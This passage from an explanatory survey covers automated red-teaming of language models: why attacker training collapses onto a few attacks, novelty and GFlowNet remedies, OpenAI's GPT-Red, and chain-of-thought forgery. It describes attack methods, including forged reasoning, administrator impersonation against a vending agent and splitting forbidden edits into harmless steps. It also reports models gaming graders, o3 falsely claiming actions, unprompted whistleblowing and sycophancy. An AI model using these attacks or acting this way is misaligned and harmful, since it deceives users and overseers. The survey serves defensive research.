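A value near 1 suggests that one defence covers both sets of attacks, and a value near 0 suggests that they need different defences. The test should run in both directions, because training on a broad set of attacks may stop a narrow set even if training on the narrow set doesn't stop the broad one.

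The Rainbow Teaming retraining experiment shows that a single figure can mislead. The retrained model resisted 99.7 percent of held-out attacks from the old searches, but a new search of the same grid still found prompts that worked 39 percent of the time. These percentages don't show whether the model had learned to refuse particular wordings or the new prompts were real variants.

Training can also make a model refuse too much. A model that refuses almost everything resists both sets even if their causes differ, so the researcher also has to check that it still answers harmless requests. Tava did this with 56 harmless prompts while training a defending model, and the number refused rose by at most two. Even with that check, the result depends on the model, the number of training examples and the length of training.

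Software is easier to test in this way because an engineer can fix the few lines responsible for one crash, rerun every saved input and see which crashes disappear. Retraining a language model changes its behaviour in many places at once, so nobody can be sure that the defence acted on the mechanism behind the failure.

Even a clean result in both directions would show only that sets A and B differ. To support a claim that B is a new class, A would have to include good examples of every known class that could plausibly explain B, and someone would have to choose them.

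## Why automated red-teaming converges on a few attacks

An automated search for attacks on a language model often finds a few that work and then repeats them. Researchers call this mode collapse. It happens because most searches reward an attack only for succeeding, so a new kind of successful attack scores no higher than a repeat of an old one.

### Two attacks that both work

Suppose an attacking model knows two tricks. Attack A succeeds 60 percent of the time and attack B 50 percent. If the model uses A for a share *q* of its attempts and B for the rest, its average success rate is:

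0.6*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.1*q*

The average reward rises with *q*, so the best policy is to use A every time. A developer would want to know about both attacks, since a fix for A may leave B working, but the reward doesn't account for this. Even if both attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time, the reward would not lead the model back to B if it happened to stop using it, because every mixture would score the same.

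The alternative is to use each attack in proportion to its reward. A then gets 0.6/1.1 of the attempts, or 55 percent, and B gets 45 percent. The average success rate is 55.5 percent, which is less than five percentage points below the rate for using A alone.

Methods of this kind often raise the reward to a power to favour stronger attacks, which can make the search collapse again. With the tenth power, A gets 86 percent of the attempts. With the hundredth power, B gets about one in 83 million.

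### Fuzzers and common paths

Fuzzers have a similar problem. Most mutated files are invalid, and the target rejects them along the same few paths. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) illustrates this with the image library libpng. A mutated copy of a valid image might have a 90 percent chance of taking the path that rejects invalid files, and a mutated copy of an invalid image a 99.999 percent chance. In the paper's ten-minute run of the fuzzer AFL on nm, a tool for inspecting compiled programs, 10 percent of the paths found received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs each, and 30 percent received only one.

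Crashes repeat too. The team worked through more than 1,200 crashes in nm that AFL's rules counted as unique, and they listed 12 flaws. They also mention an earlier fuzzer that came close to rewarding success alone by giving more time to files that had already caused crashes. This biased it towards producing more crashes from errors it had already found.

AFLFast, the team's modified version of AFL, shifts effort to rare paths. Each time it picks a saved file, it sets the number of mutated copies to:

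copies = min(*c* × 2ˢ / *f*, *M*)

Here *s* is the number of times AFLFast has picked the file before, *f* is the number of inputs that have taken the same path, and *M* is an upper limit. The factor *c* comes from AFL's estimate of how promising the file is. A new file gets a short trial, then a larger allowance each time it is picked again, unless many inputs have already taken its path.

AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities in nm. It found six of them about seven times faster than AFL on average, and AFL missed the other three in all eight of its 24-hour runs. A collaborating team tried both fuzzers on 150 competition programs, where AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. In one run, AFLFast found seven errors that AFL missed but missed four that AFL found.

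AFLFast mutates files the same way AFL does, so Böhme and colleagues expect it to expose the same vulnerabilities, but sooner. The nine vulnerabilities it found were buffer overflows, uses of freed memory and other familiar memory errors.

A fuzzer can also avoid common paths too strongly. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) describes a run in which AFLFast found no new paths after 106 minutes, while AFL kept finding them until it crashed the program. AFLFast's allowances can become tiny as *f* grows, and setting a minimum let it find the bug. FairFuzz, a later fuzzer, instead favours mutations that keep a file on a rare branch. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), this improved coverage and crash discovery.

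### The "invisible" questions

Collapse appeared in some of the earliest work that trained language models to attack other models. In the Gopher experiment by Perez and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies from 3.7 percent to over 40 percent, but 78 percent of the attacking model's questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

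The researchers had expected some collapse and added a KL penalty, which lowers the attacker's reward the further its word probabilities drift from those of the model it started as. The "invisible" questions came from the weakest of three penalties. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human attackers and about as good at drawing offensive replies.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated these methods with smaller models. Its most successful attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, drew offensive replies 69 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent for an untrained one. Self-BLEU, which rises as prompts share more wording, went from 37 to 59. Another attacker, trained by reinforcement learning from a weaker starting point, reached only 4 percent, and its self-BLEU hardly changed. In these runs, reinforcement learning reduced variety only when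 the attacker became successful.

### Where the narrowing starts

Tava's earlier experiment showed that attackers lose variety as they train, and *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looked for the cause. In each round, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and each attack earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training weights each attack by how its reward compares with the average for the same request. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, whether the four successes used four tricks or one.

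The attacker's range of attacks narrowed sooner against a fixed defending model than against one that was also training. After 12 rounds, its attacks kept 50 percent of their original spread against the fixed defender, compared with 89 percent against the one that was training. GPT-Red likewise collapsed when it trained against a single defender. This is evidence against one suspected cause of the narrowing, that the defender learns to refuse attacks that used to work and so leaves the attacker fewer options. The size of the training steps made little difference.

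From the first round onwards, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. Successes are therefore already concentrated in a narrow group of attacks, and the reward probably reinforces this concentration. Tava ran each version only once and doesn't claim to have established a single cause.

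### Rewards for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, paid the attacker extra for prompts unlike those it had already written. Their reward has five parts:

reward = harm − *β* × drift + *λ*₀ × randomness + *λ*₁ × new wording + *λ*₂ × new meaning

Harm is a classifier's score for the target's reply, and drift is the KL penalty. The last two terms use self-BLEU and embeddings to compare each prompt with all earlier ones, so an attack receives a lower reward each time the attacker repeats it. In the two-attack example, B becomes the better choice once its novelty bonus exceeds A's by more than 0.1.

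The researchers trained a small attacker, the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three times for each setup. Its prompts drew toxic replies at least as often as those of an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they varied more in wording and meaning. Neither a stronger KL penalty nor more random sampling did as well. An attacker that chooses at random can still be choosing from the same few prompts, so it helps to keep a record of what it has already tried.

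Against the safety-trained Llama 2-chat 7B, the attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier labeled toxic. The published examples look more like confused refusals than serious harm. Asked for the most important thing a child can do for a parent, the model answered that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the classifier gave this reply an 85 percent chance of being toxic. Another reply, rated at 51 percent, denied that college football was a real activity. The search had therefore probably found weaknesses in the classifier as well as in the model.

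### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. For a prompt *x*, training tries to reduce this error:

error = (log(*Z* × *p*(*x*)) − log *R*(*x*))²

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes *x*, *R*(*x*) is the reward, and *Z* is a number learned during training. If the error is zero for every prompt, then *p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. For attacks A and B, *Z* would be 1.1, which gives the 55 and 45 percent split.

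The reward combined the toxicity of the reply with how natural the prompt looked. Too much weight on toxicity could produce odd text that the classifier misjudged, and too much on naturalness produced harmless prompts. The right balance was harder to find when the target had safety training, probably because few prompts earned a high reward. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which they kept the first-stage prompts that were both natural and effective and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them equally.

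The table shows how often prompts from attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, drew toxic replies. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Training | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a novelty reward | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
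| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

The attacker in the first row wrote almost the same prompt every time. Training with novelty rewards produced no successful attacks in this case or against Llama 2-chat 7B, although Hong and colleagues had counted 196 successes against that model. The two teams used different classifiers for Llama 2-chat 7B, which may explain part of the disagreement.

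However, proportional sampling applies to individual prompts, not to types of attack. If attack A can be worded in 1,000 ways and attack B in ten, A gets 99 percent of the attempts.

GFlowNets can also collapse, especially when the reward is noisy. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) makes training steadier by comparing prompts in pairs. The attacker then only has to match the ratio between two rewards (6 to 5 for A and B), without estimating *Z*. The method also includes a component that keeps the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish.

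### A separate goal for each attack

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write thousands of goals, each with its own test of success. One goal was to make an assistant urge the user to exercise daily, and its test checked whether the reply did so. The attacker earns its reward for meeting the goal it received, so a single attack can't succeed at every goal.

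An attacker could still use one tactic for all its goals. The OpenAI team therefore had it write several attacks in a row and rewarded it for making each one different from the previous ones. To compare tactics instead of topics, they removed the part of each attack's embedding that the goals accounted for. They also penalised length, because the attacker could make its prompts look varied by adding arbitrary text.

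They trained three attackers with each method to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity is based on embedding distance, and higher is more varied.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward without diversity terms | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
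| Separate goals, several attacks in a row | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The goals contributed less to these jailbreaks than the design suggests, because the reward also included a general moderation score and the attackers mostly optimized for that. The method with separate goals succeeded on the goals' own tests only 15 percent of the time, and the two methods that wrote several attacks in a row only 3 percent. For prompt injection, where the goals' tests were the only measure of success, the trained attackers succeeded 32 to 42 percent of the time, and their attacks stayed almost as varied as an untrained attacker's.

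### Rewards for new strategies

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to reward strategies directly. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with two existing prompt-injection attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. During training, PISmith succeeded against the model Qwen3-4B 69 percent of the time and RL-Hammer 33 percent. The researchers then trained separate copies of Qwen to resist the attacks each had found, and tested both copies on three unseen attacks. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence, although PISmith had succeeded about twice as often in training. The strongest unseen attack succeeded 47.5 percent of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5 percent against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

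Both attackers already had measures against repetition, but these rewarded differences in the text, so rewording the same attack could satisfy them. He and colleagues instead break attacks into reusable components, such as a claim that the user's task is already complete. A successful attack earns extra reward if the components found so far can't account for it. Adaptive attackers succeeded against agents trained on these attacks in 0 to 10 percent of cases on AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents. The team also changed how it trained the agents, so the variety of attacks isn't the only possible reason for the low rate.

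The other paper, *CoFiBreak* (2026), covers jailbreaks spread over several messages. It notes that embedding distance depends partly on what an attack asks for, and it rewards the attacker for covering more strategies and varying its content independently of the request. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the best competing method. The list of strategies is fixed, though, so the reward can't count a new one that appears during training.

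### When novelty pays too well

Some made-up numbers show how a novelty reward can go wrong.

| Prompt | Success | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of a known attack | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Same trick, reworded | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| New trick | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the search adds success and novelty scores together, gibberish can score higher than a new attack. Lee and colleagues saw something like this against Llama 2-chat 7B, where the attacker with novelty rewards wrote more varied prompts than the GFlowNet but none that worked. Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards instead, so a prompt that always fails receives no reward. *CDE* (2025), a method for training language models in general, caps the novelty bonus at a fraction of the main reward, which has a similar effect.

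Neither change stops rewording, which has the highest score in both columns. A new attack that rarely works at first can score lower than a polished rewording of an old one until the novelty measure classifies the rewording as the same attack.

### Signs of collapse in a red-teaming report

A reader who has only the published results can look for several warning signs:

- One word, opening or story appears in most of the successful attacks, like "invisible" in the Gopher experiment.
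- The report measures variety across all attempts and not just the successful ones. Varied failures can hide a narrow set of successes.
- It counts groups of attacks without giving the size of the largest, which can hold nearly all of them, as in one of Shelar and Desell's setups.
- Variety drops sharply as the success rate rises, although some decline is normal.
- The attacks fail on almost every other model. Those models may simply be more robust, so it helps to know whether other methods' attacks work on them.
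- Training on the attacks gives little protection against unseen ones.
- The printed examples are hand-picked. A random sample can show repetition that the scores miss. Beutel and colleagues found the curiosity-trained attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye", although their diversity score was four times that of the attacker trained without diversity terms.

### Wider coverage or new classes

None of these remedies has clearly produced a new failure class. The evidence so far is that they produce a wider range of known kinds of attack, which is still useful for training defences. The experiments also weren't designed to identify new classes. They counted toxic replies, jailbreaks or successful prompt injections, and measured how much the attacks varied in text, style or strategy.

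*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question because its search keeps explanations of why attacks work instead of the attacks themselves. Before designing an attack on a coding agent, the system has to write down why the attack should work and what evidence would refute that explanation. It keeps the explanation only after at least three tests have confirmed it. In one case, six routine edits, each harmless by itself, together removed a security check from a software project.

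The search produced 117 explanations in eight families, and a core group of these recurred across agents. Attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47 percent of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 33 percent for the best competing method. Splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps is an old way around a model's restrictions, so the six-edit example is at most a variant of that method.

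Mao and colleagues also repaired the conditions that their explanations identified, which cut the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points. They applied all the repairs together, so the result doesn't show whether the eight families need separate defences.

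## What open-ended red-teaming of AI systems has found

GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to train an attacker that doesn't just repeat a few attacks. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented. They built the attacker to discover new prompt injections, so its results show what automated red-teaming can find with ample computing power.

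### How GPT-Red trains

Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of several defending models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside server.
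3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises the draft.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. If this breaks the rules, it earns nothing.
5. The program inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

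In step 3, GPT-Red often receives both the defender's reply and the probability of each piece of it. These probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to succeeding, which guides the search much as code coverage guides a fuzzer. In one case, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and testing which group contained it.

The rules bar the attacker from changing things a real attacker couldn't, such as the search tool itself. Ordinary code and language models check that each attack follows the rules, and sometimes check its length and format. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject prompts that no real user would plausibly write, and prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation. These restrictions make the attacks it finds more realistic, but they exclude some failures. For example, GPT-Red normally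 can't find an attack that requires changing two separate tool responses.

The checks on whether an attack succeeded were less reliable in some of OpenAI's related experiments. One defender had instructions never to output certain symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases like this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's next model, reports that later tests used better grading.

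### One defender or many

GPT-Red collapsed when it trained against a single defender. Training it against many defenders reduced the collapse, especially when they were robust to different attacks, because it had to probe each one for its particular weaknesses.

Researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well. The attacker had evidently learned to tailor its attacks to each defender, but it may have been using the same few mechanisms with different wording.

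The attacks also became more complex during training. Early ones simply told the defender to ignore its instructions. The attacker's success rate fell each time the defenders learned to resist a strategy, and rose again when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker beat nearly all the defenders more often than earlier versions did, so it was gaining new skills without forgetting old ones.

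### Results against people and GPT-5.6

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, using GPT-5.1 as the target. According to the announcement accompanying the paper by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and the human contestants in 13 percent. Some of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the target first.

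The contest also fixed the scenarios and the attacker's goals, so it measured skill at finding a working attack within those limits. In a footnote to the comparison, Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red". The OpenAI system card describes GPT-Red as particularly strong at attacks that use "human-like strategies".

One such attack worked on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also cancelled another customer's order and had the agent order a costly new item to sell for 50 cents. The price change is an instance of prompt injection that used an old trick, pretending to be someone with authority.

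OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the training clearly helped. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded. None of the contest's human-written attacks worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. OpenAI also kept whole types of task and the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks out of training to use as harder tests, in which the new model resisted 50 to 89 percent of the attacks.

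The retraining experiment with Rainbow Teaming showed that running the attacker again is a better test than replaying its old attacks. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better than 4 percent.

The improvement was mostly limited to prompt injection. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, was about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had spent less of its training on jailbreaks, so this is only weak evidence for treating prompt injection and jailbreaks as separate classes.

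### Who found forged reasoning first

The strongest candidate for a new failure class found by GPT-Red is an attack that imitates the defender's chain of thought. In their announcement, Wallace and colleagues call it "a novel class" of direct prompt injection and credit an early version of GPT-Red with finding it. The paper more cautiously describes the attack as "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and says that others found it concurrently.

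People did that other work. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) call the attack CoT Forgery, short for chain-of-thought forgery. Ye and Cui had already entered it in a public contest to red-team gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Durner, a fellow contestant, names their entry as his favourite in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. He describes how they added invented reasoning about an invented policy to a user's message.

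OpenAI ran this contest, and the entries were in by late August 2025. In *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), dated 27 August, MCML congratulated another team on its placing among more than 600. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it had trained GPT-Red's precursors over the previous six months. So people probably found the attack first, and OpenAI had probably already received a description of it.

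GPT-Red may still have reached the attack by trial and error. But its precursors were language models trained on large amounts of text, which may have included the contest entry or discussion of it, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues described an earlier version in *H-CoT* in February 2025. They took the reasoning that models displayed to users, altered it and put it back into the request. They tested this on 50 dangerous requests disguised as teaching material. OpenAI's o1 refused about 98 percent of such requests without the attack, but in some cases less than 2 percent with it. The paper was also the researchers' report to OpenAI on early safety testing of o3-mini.

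CoT Forgery can be used even when the target doesn't display its reasoning, because another language model writes an imitation of it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues also attacked gpt-oss-20b with fake reasoning, repeating a compliant-sounding passage up to 1,500 times. So several groups of people had explored this weakness without a trained attacker.

### Why models believe it

A chatbot receives one stream of text, with markers that label each part as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues designed their attack to test their suspicion that models judge the source of a passage mainly by how it sounds and largely ignore the label. They call this role confusion.

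The researchers first tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. Standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 percent of the time. With forged reasoning added, the rate was above 80 percent for three of the models and 17 to 52 percent for the GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications succeeded 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent, so compliance did not depend on a good argument. When the researchers rephrased the same arguments to no longer sound like the model's reasoning, success fell from 61 to 10 percent.

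The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of the five labels and trained the probes to identify the label. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the label's effect.

The researchers then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe put the average probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning at 85 percent. The average was 83 percent with no labels, and still 85 percent when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. The reasoning's style had the same effect inside the model as the label, and it overrode the label when the two conflicted.

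The probe's reading also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts with forged reasoning, the group that registered least strongly as reasoning in the model succeeded 9 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the group that registered most strongly.

### A variant or a new class

Forged reasoning can reasonably be called a new failure class. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to rank instructions by their source, yet Wallace and colleagues report that the model resisted only 5.2 percent of forged-reasoning attacks in their hard tests. In a separate OpenAI test, it resisted 65 percent of known injections placed in connected services such as email. A later revision of the 2024 survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* puts attacks on reasoning in their own category and calls the chain of thought "a fundamentally new attack surface". Models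 without a separate reasoning stage don't have this weakness in the same form.

Ye and colleagues themselves provide the best argument against treating forged reasoning as a new failure class. They wrapped one fixed command to steal data in 212 different framings, many of which explicitly claimed that the command came from the user, and hid them in web pages that an agent was asked to summarise. The more the command looked like user text to the model, the more often the agent obeyed, from 2 percent of the time in the lowest group to 70 percent in the highest. Ordinary prompt injection and forged reasoning therefore seem to exploit the same mistake about who is speaking.

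This supports grading forged reasoning as a variant, since a model that reliably tracked where text came from should resist both attacks. The grade could change, because nobody has yet shown that one such defence stops both. The probes also covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

GPT-5.6 resists 95.9 percent of the forged-reasoning attacks in OpenAI's hard tests, but this doesn't show whether it has learned to track where text comes from or to recognise what forged reasoning usually looks like. Ye and colleagues warn that with the second kind of defence, a model that becomes suspicious of text resembling its own reasoning may also come to trust its real reasoning less.

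Forged reasoning also makes it harder to separate prompt injection from jailbreaks, because it works both in a web page that an agent reads and in a user's own message to a chatbot. If role confusion defines the class, jailbreaks that impersonate a more trusted source belong with prompt injection, but those that rely on a fictional story do not.

### Searches that keep strategies

GPT-Red stores what it learns in its weights, so its discoveries are hard to list. Other systems keep a written record. AutoDAN-Turbo, which Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential early example. It starts with an empty library of strategies. One language model writes jailbreaks, and another scores the target's replies. When a new attempt scores higher than an earlier one, a third model describes what changed and saves the description as a strategy. The system retrieves that strategy later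 when a target gives a similar reply.

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 88.5 percent of the time against a version of GPT-4, and 93.4 percent with human-designed strategies added. Its search began with an empty library of strategies, but the models that wrote and described the attacks had already been trained on a great deal of text about persuasion, fiction and probably jailbreaks.

Agent Hacks Agents has stricter rules for what it saves. Because it commits to each explanation before designing the attack, it can't invent a reason afterwards. A separate agent then compares the result with the explanation and marks it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The system keeps an explanation if at least one confirmed attack caused the harmful outcome and:

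confirmed ≥ 3 and (confirmed + 1)/(conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in three tests give 4/5, or 0.8, which passes, while three in five give 4/7, or about 0.57, which doesn't. Adding one to the confirmations and two to the tests keeps a short run of luck from being scored as certainty.

Every ten rounds, a critic reviews the collection for gaps, weak explanations and attacks that exploit the scoring. When Mao and colleagues removed the critic, the success rate during the search fell only from 74 to 72 percent, but the rate on new tasks fell by almost 18 percentage points. A search can evidently have a high success rate while it collects explanations that don't apply to other cases.

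The researchers also compared several systems' saved material on new tasks, with one attempt per task and no further searching. The table shows each system's results averaged over two coding agents, each running three models.

| Set of tasks | Agent Hacks Agents | AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies | Attacks published with the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 76% | 50% | 60% |
| AgentDyn | 23% | 6% | 8% |
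| DTap | 42% | 35% | 43% |

The last column is a demanding comparison because the published attacks existed before the search began. AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies did worse than those attacks on all three sets. Agent Hacks Agents did much better than them on two sets and about the same on the third. Its explanations are clearly useful, but a higher success rate doesn't show that they are new.

To show that a saved strategy is new, a researcher would have to rule out that it came from the seed examples or from the training data of the models that run the search, here Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For attacks hidden in web pages or files, Mao and colleagues gave every system seed examples from a public contest. Nobody outside the companies that made the models can search the training data, and even if it contained no matching document, a model could have combined two familiar ideas.

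One explanation in the paper is that an agent may not check a person's claim to own a resource before making a protected change for them. Access-control failures of this kind long predate language models. Such examples show at most that a new product has a known weakness or a variant of one, which is still worth knowing. None of the published success rates is for a strategy identified as absent from both sources.

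*Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that reorganises a team of attacking agents during a test, for instance by passing one agent's notes to another. It starts each case with an empty history, so it doesn't accumulate discoveries from one case to the next. Compared with a strong earlier system, it raised the success rate by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points and used over a third fewer tokens. The test behaviours came from a fixed list, so the search found more efficient ways to produce failures that people had already described.

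### Looking for bad behaviour without an attacker

A model can also fail when nobody is trying to break it. Searches for such failures need a broader oracle because there is no specific result to check for, such as a stolen file or a forbidden answer.

Automated Capability Discovery, which Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2025, uses one language model as a scientist to test another model, or itself. The scientist model invents tasks, writes the scoring instructions, and tries to make each task interestingly different from those it has already tried. The system generated thousands of tasks and grouped them into dozens of areas of strength and weakness.

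The researchers didn't list these areas beforehand, which makes this one of the most open searches so far. But a failure here means doing badly at a task the scientist model generated and could score. The method is therefore well suited to finding gaps in competence and is less likely to reveal harmful behaviour that the scientist model wouldn't generate a test for or would classify as normal.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains "investigator agents" to write prompts that produce a behaviour a person has described. In this form, the person chooses the failure and the agent discovers only how to trigger it.

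Transluce's work on OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 was more open-ended. While testing an early version, the researchers noticed that it claimed to have taken actions it couldn't take, such as running code on a laptop, and defended these claims when challenged. After recognising this pattern themselves, they built an investigator agent to produce more examples and measure how far the behaviour extended, including to other models. The invented actions are probably a variant of a known problem, language models inventing facts.

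Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, covers a wider range of behaviour. A researcher writes a short description of a situation. An auditing model then simulates the user and the tools over many turns, and a judge model scores the conversation for problems such as deception, flattery and attempts to gain power. Anthropic first tested 14 models with 111 of these descriptions, and Petri 2.0 added 70 more in January 2026.

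In some runs, models working inside a fictional company tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic's researchers then varied the situation and found that models sometimes reported plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. This overreaction was a useful finding, but it came from a follow-up that people designed, and Anthropic had described unprompted whistleblowing in Claude Opus 4 five months earlier.

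Petri's scoring rubric partly determines what it can find. The judge mostly scores listed behaviours, so its summary can rank models only on those. The judge also gives some broader ratings, such as how concerning a conversation is, which could draw attention to an unlisted behaviour. A person would then have to read the conversation and recognise what was new about it.

### Failures that people noticed first

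People have also found failures in language models by using them, or while studying something else. Researchers found the glitch tokens while trying to group a model's vocabulary. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger’s Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a systematic search tool on gpt-oss-20b, but they identified and named the failure patterns themselves. In one, "quant fever", the model puts meeting numerical targets ahead of following other instructions.

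In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's automated tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It withdrew the update within days of users complaining. Researchers had already described sycophancy in language models, so the failure belonged to a known class.

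Emergent misalignment is more plausibly a new class. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave people. The researchers found this by accident while studying a different question.

This failure appears to happen because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes how a model behaves in general. When the researchers altered the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the wider effect largely disappeared. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection don't address this cause, because no attacker has to supply a prompt. A search like Petri could have detected the hostile answers, but only after someone had trained the model on the flawed code. GPT-Red and the other systems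 here vary the inputs to a trained model, so they don't search the training data that caused this failure.
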